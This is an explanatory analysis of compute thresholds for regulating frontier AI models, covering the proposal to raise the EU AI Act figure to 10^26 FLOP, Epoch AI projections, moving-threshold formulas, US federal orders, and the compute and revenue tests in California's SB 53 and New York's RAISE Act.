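They argue that a compute threshold cannot correspond to a fixed level of capability for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less compute. It can still identify the most advanced models at a given time, and they would use it to find the top 10 to 20 so that the authorities could concentrate on those. In their view, 10^25 already captured too many.

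In setting the figure, they would balance the risks that lawmakers want to cover, the regulator's resources and the cost to providers. They also list three developments that should move it over time:

- More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since less compute is then enough for the same capabilities.
- Society's adaptation is a reason to raise it. A model that was once risky may stop being so after people have built defences, some of them using other AI models.
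- Limited staff is another reason to raise it, because any reduction would greatly increase the number of models to assess.

Erben and colleagues make their recommendation tentatively. They write that there is no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models. They also say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The choice depends on the threshold's purpose, which they leave to policymakers. It could help regulators see what is coming next, or it could cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability. A threshold of 10^26 suits the first aim, but the second would require lowering the figure as algorithms improved.

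When Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, it was too high to meet their target of capturing 10 to 20 models. By Epoch AI's estimates, between two and four models had passed that level by August 2025: Grok-3, Grok 4, perhaps Claude Opus 4 and perhaps GPT-4.5. The existing threshold captured 33, so meeting the target required a figure between the two. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have captured at least eight models with known estimates. Grok-2 was exactly at that threshold, and several other models were too poorly documented to place. However, regulators have to set a figure for the following years, and Erben and colleagues could reasonably have expected more models to reach 10^26 soon.

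More seriously, some of the best models would have fallen below the higher threshold. GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released five days after the European duties began, was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission had already adopted the recommendation, the Act would not have presumed that GPT-5 posed systemic risk. Erben and colleagues accept that a threshold will miss some models and rely on the Commission's power to designate them. At 10^26, the Commission would have needed that power for some of the best-known AI models, and each designation would have required an assessment of the model's capabilities. These assessments would have taken some of the staff time that the higher threshold was meant to save.

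### How long 10^26 would stay selective

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, which allows the proposal to be tested against later years. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, also co-wrote the study, so the projection is not fully independent of it. Epoch AI's method first projects the compute of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then distributes other models below that maximum according to the pattern since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

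| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later. At a steady rate of growth, it would have passed 20 in August 2026, the month the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A threshold of 10^26 would have met the target of 10 to 20 models for about eight months. After that, the count roughly doubles every year.

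The conservative scenario is more favorable to the proposal. In it, the count is 10 at the start of 2027 and does not reach 20 until early 2028. Investment in the largest clusters levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level. The smaller flagship models of 2025 fit this scenario better than the median one, although companies were still increasing their overall spending on computing.

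These totals are cumulative, so they include models that developers have since replaced. A regulator interested only in models still on the market would have fewer to examine. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. If a regulator treated such versions separately, it would have more models to examine.

Nobody appears to have published an actual count of models above 10^26 FLOP for 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP cannot be used instead, because it did not grow between mid-2025 and November 2026. The projection for the start of 2027, now only weeks away, is therefore untested.

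### Regular reviews and a moving line

Erben and colleagues knew that a new fixed number would also become outdated. At the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario, raising the threshold tenfold offsets about 18 months of growth. They therefore propose two ways to keep the figure current, which could be used together.

One option is for the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. The AI Office could also call an extra review after an important development. Evidence on algorithms is hard to get, because measuring the effect of one technique means training models with and without it, which is very expensive. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities could pay for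 such experiments.

Reviews at this pace are awkward to combine with the legal procedure, which gives the Parliament and the Council at least three months, and up to six, to object to each delegated act. If every review led to a new figure, companies could be waiting for one change to take effect while officials prepared the next, so most reviews would probably have to leave the figure unchanged.

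The other option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it one order of magnitude below, at a tenth of that run's compute. Applied to Epoch AI's estimates for released models, the formula would have given these thresholds:

| Date | Largest known training run (FLOP) | Threshold at one tenth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 5.0 × 10^24 |
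| December 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | about 5 × 10^25 |

The formula would have given a lower threshold than 10^25 for more than a year. At the end of 2024 it would have covered models such as Qwen-2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini, which the real presumption probably missed, though DeepSeek-V3 would still have been below the threshold. The threshold would then have risen ninefold in a single step because xAI had finished a very large model. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen below it, although none had become less capable.

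To avoid such jumps, Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend in the compute of leading models instead of the latest record. A threshold that started at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2023 and grew 4.6-fold a year would have reached 2.3 × 10^25 a year later and about 1.1 × 10^26 at the end of 2025, close to the figure they recommend. By the end of 2026 it would be near 5 × 10^26. This method is smoother, but it assumes that the best models follow the trend, which GPT-5 did not do.

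A moving line would at least reduce the number of models covered. One input to Epoch AI's projection is the number of notable models published each year with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which is the same group the formula picks out. The median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, compared with a running total of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP. The conservative scenario has 3 and the aggressive one 56. A regulator could manage these numbers unless the aggressive scenario comes true.

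To apply the formula, officials would need to know how much compute the largest training run used. Outside estimates are unreliable, and those for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of three. Notifications from providers would be better, but a provider might understate its compute or never declare a run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, keeping a register of large clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. They doubt whether the Act lets the Commission impose the requirement on cloud companies. It is also unclear whether a power to "amend the thresholds" allows the Commission to replace a number with a formula.

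### The Commerce Department's wider power

The American order gave officials more freedom than the AI Act does. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the order's 10^26 threshold as a placeholder that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The department could have raised or lowered the figure, added a test of capabilities or dropped compute altogether. It made one attempt, a rule proposed in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure.

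According to the same paper, an agency can change a regulation far more easily than Congress can change a law, and it usually has more technical expertise. But a law has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Congress can combine the two by writing a broad definition into law and letting an agency fill in the details. The AI Act has a similar structure, since the Commission can change the threshold but only lawmakers can change the definition.

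The order relied on the Defense Production Act rather than a law about AI, so a court might have asked whether Congress had intended that act to cover AI models. Recent changes in American law would have made a challenge easier. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court also expects an agency to show clear authority from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance. A court challenge proved unnecessary because a new president could remove the threshold by revoking the order.

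### 10^26 in state law

Legislators in California and New York kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but added a financial one, so that the rules would apply mainly to large companies.

The two versions of SB 1047, California's first attempt, addressed opposite worries about a fixed number. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was meant to catch models that performed as well with less compute. It would have been hard to apply, because no developer released a model above 10^26 in 2024, so there were no benchmark scores to compare with.

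After companies and others complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the benchmark test with a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices. The benchmark test was meant to catch capable models that fell below the compute threshold as algorithms improved, whereas the cost test was meant to exclude models that became cheap to train as computing prices fell.

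*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that the cost test changed nothing at first, since a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Whether it did depends on the arithmetic used in training. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, such a run costs about $140 million in 16-bit arithmetic but only $69 million in 8-bit. A developer using 8-bit arithmetic could therefore have gone up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. If prices halved, so could a developer using 16-bit. Under the cost test, falling prices would thus have raised the effective threshold without any decision by officials.

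The final bill also applied to companies that adapted a covered model, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. For an original model of 10^26 operations, that compute figure is almost the same as the European one, under which a company becomes a provider after using a third of the original compute. For larger models, the European limit rises, while the Californian one would have stayed the same. From January 2027, a state agency could have reset both compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts.

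Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, a point the federal order had left open. Any developer whose model exceeds that figure must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. The law's financial threshold applies to the company instead of the model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

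Because SB 53 uses a revenue test rather than a cost test, cheaper chips do not take a rich company's models out of the law, and a small firm that reaches 10^26 FLOP avoids the heaviest duties until its revenue grows. But the compute figure is harder to change under SB 53 than it would have been under SB 1047. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

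New York adopted a law similar to California's. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost test of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the cost test with California's revenue test of $500 million.

| Measure | Compute test | Added test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Above 10^26, or performance to match | None | Replaced by the final version |
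| SB 1047, final version | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Signed in December 2025 |

### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which uses capability tests instead of a compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The agencies must also decide how well a model has to do to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

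Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If the model qualifies, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the company chooses with the government. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order just over a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some people involved wanted compulsory testing. David Sacks, a former White House official who still advises on AI, secured the voluntary framework and a shorter testing period. Axios links the order to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious cybersecurity weaknesses.

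Testing for a dangerous ability addresses the main objection to 10^26, because a small model that is good at finding software flaws can qualify and a very large one that is bad at it need not. If a model improves after its main training, a new test can detect the change. The government also no longer has to guess how much compute the next generation will use. But the tests cover only one kind of danger, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Biden's definition covered both dangers.

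Companies have also lost some certainty. Under the 2023 order, a developer could tell from its own plans, months before training ended, whether it would have to report. Now it has to ask officials, who measure its model with secret tests. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, advise developers to start their own assessments of their models' cyber abilities and to obtain security clearances for staff who will deal with the government.

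The biggest difference is that Biden's order required companies to report plans for large training runs, while under Trump's a company can keep a dangerous model secret from the government without violating the order. Levi and colleagues expect some pressure to join the voluntary framework, because companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. They also think the framework could become the basis for stricter federal oversight.
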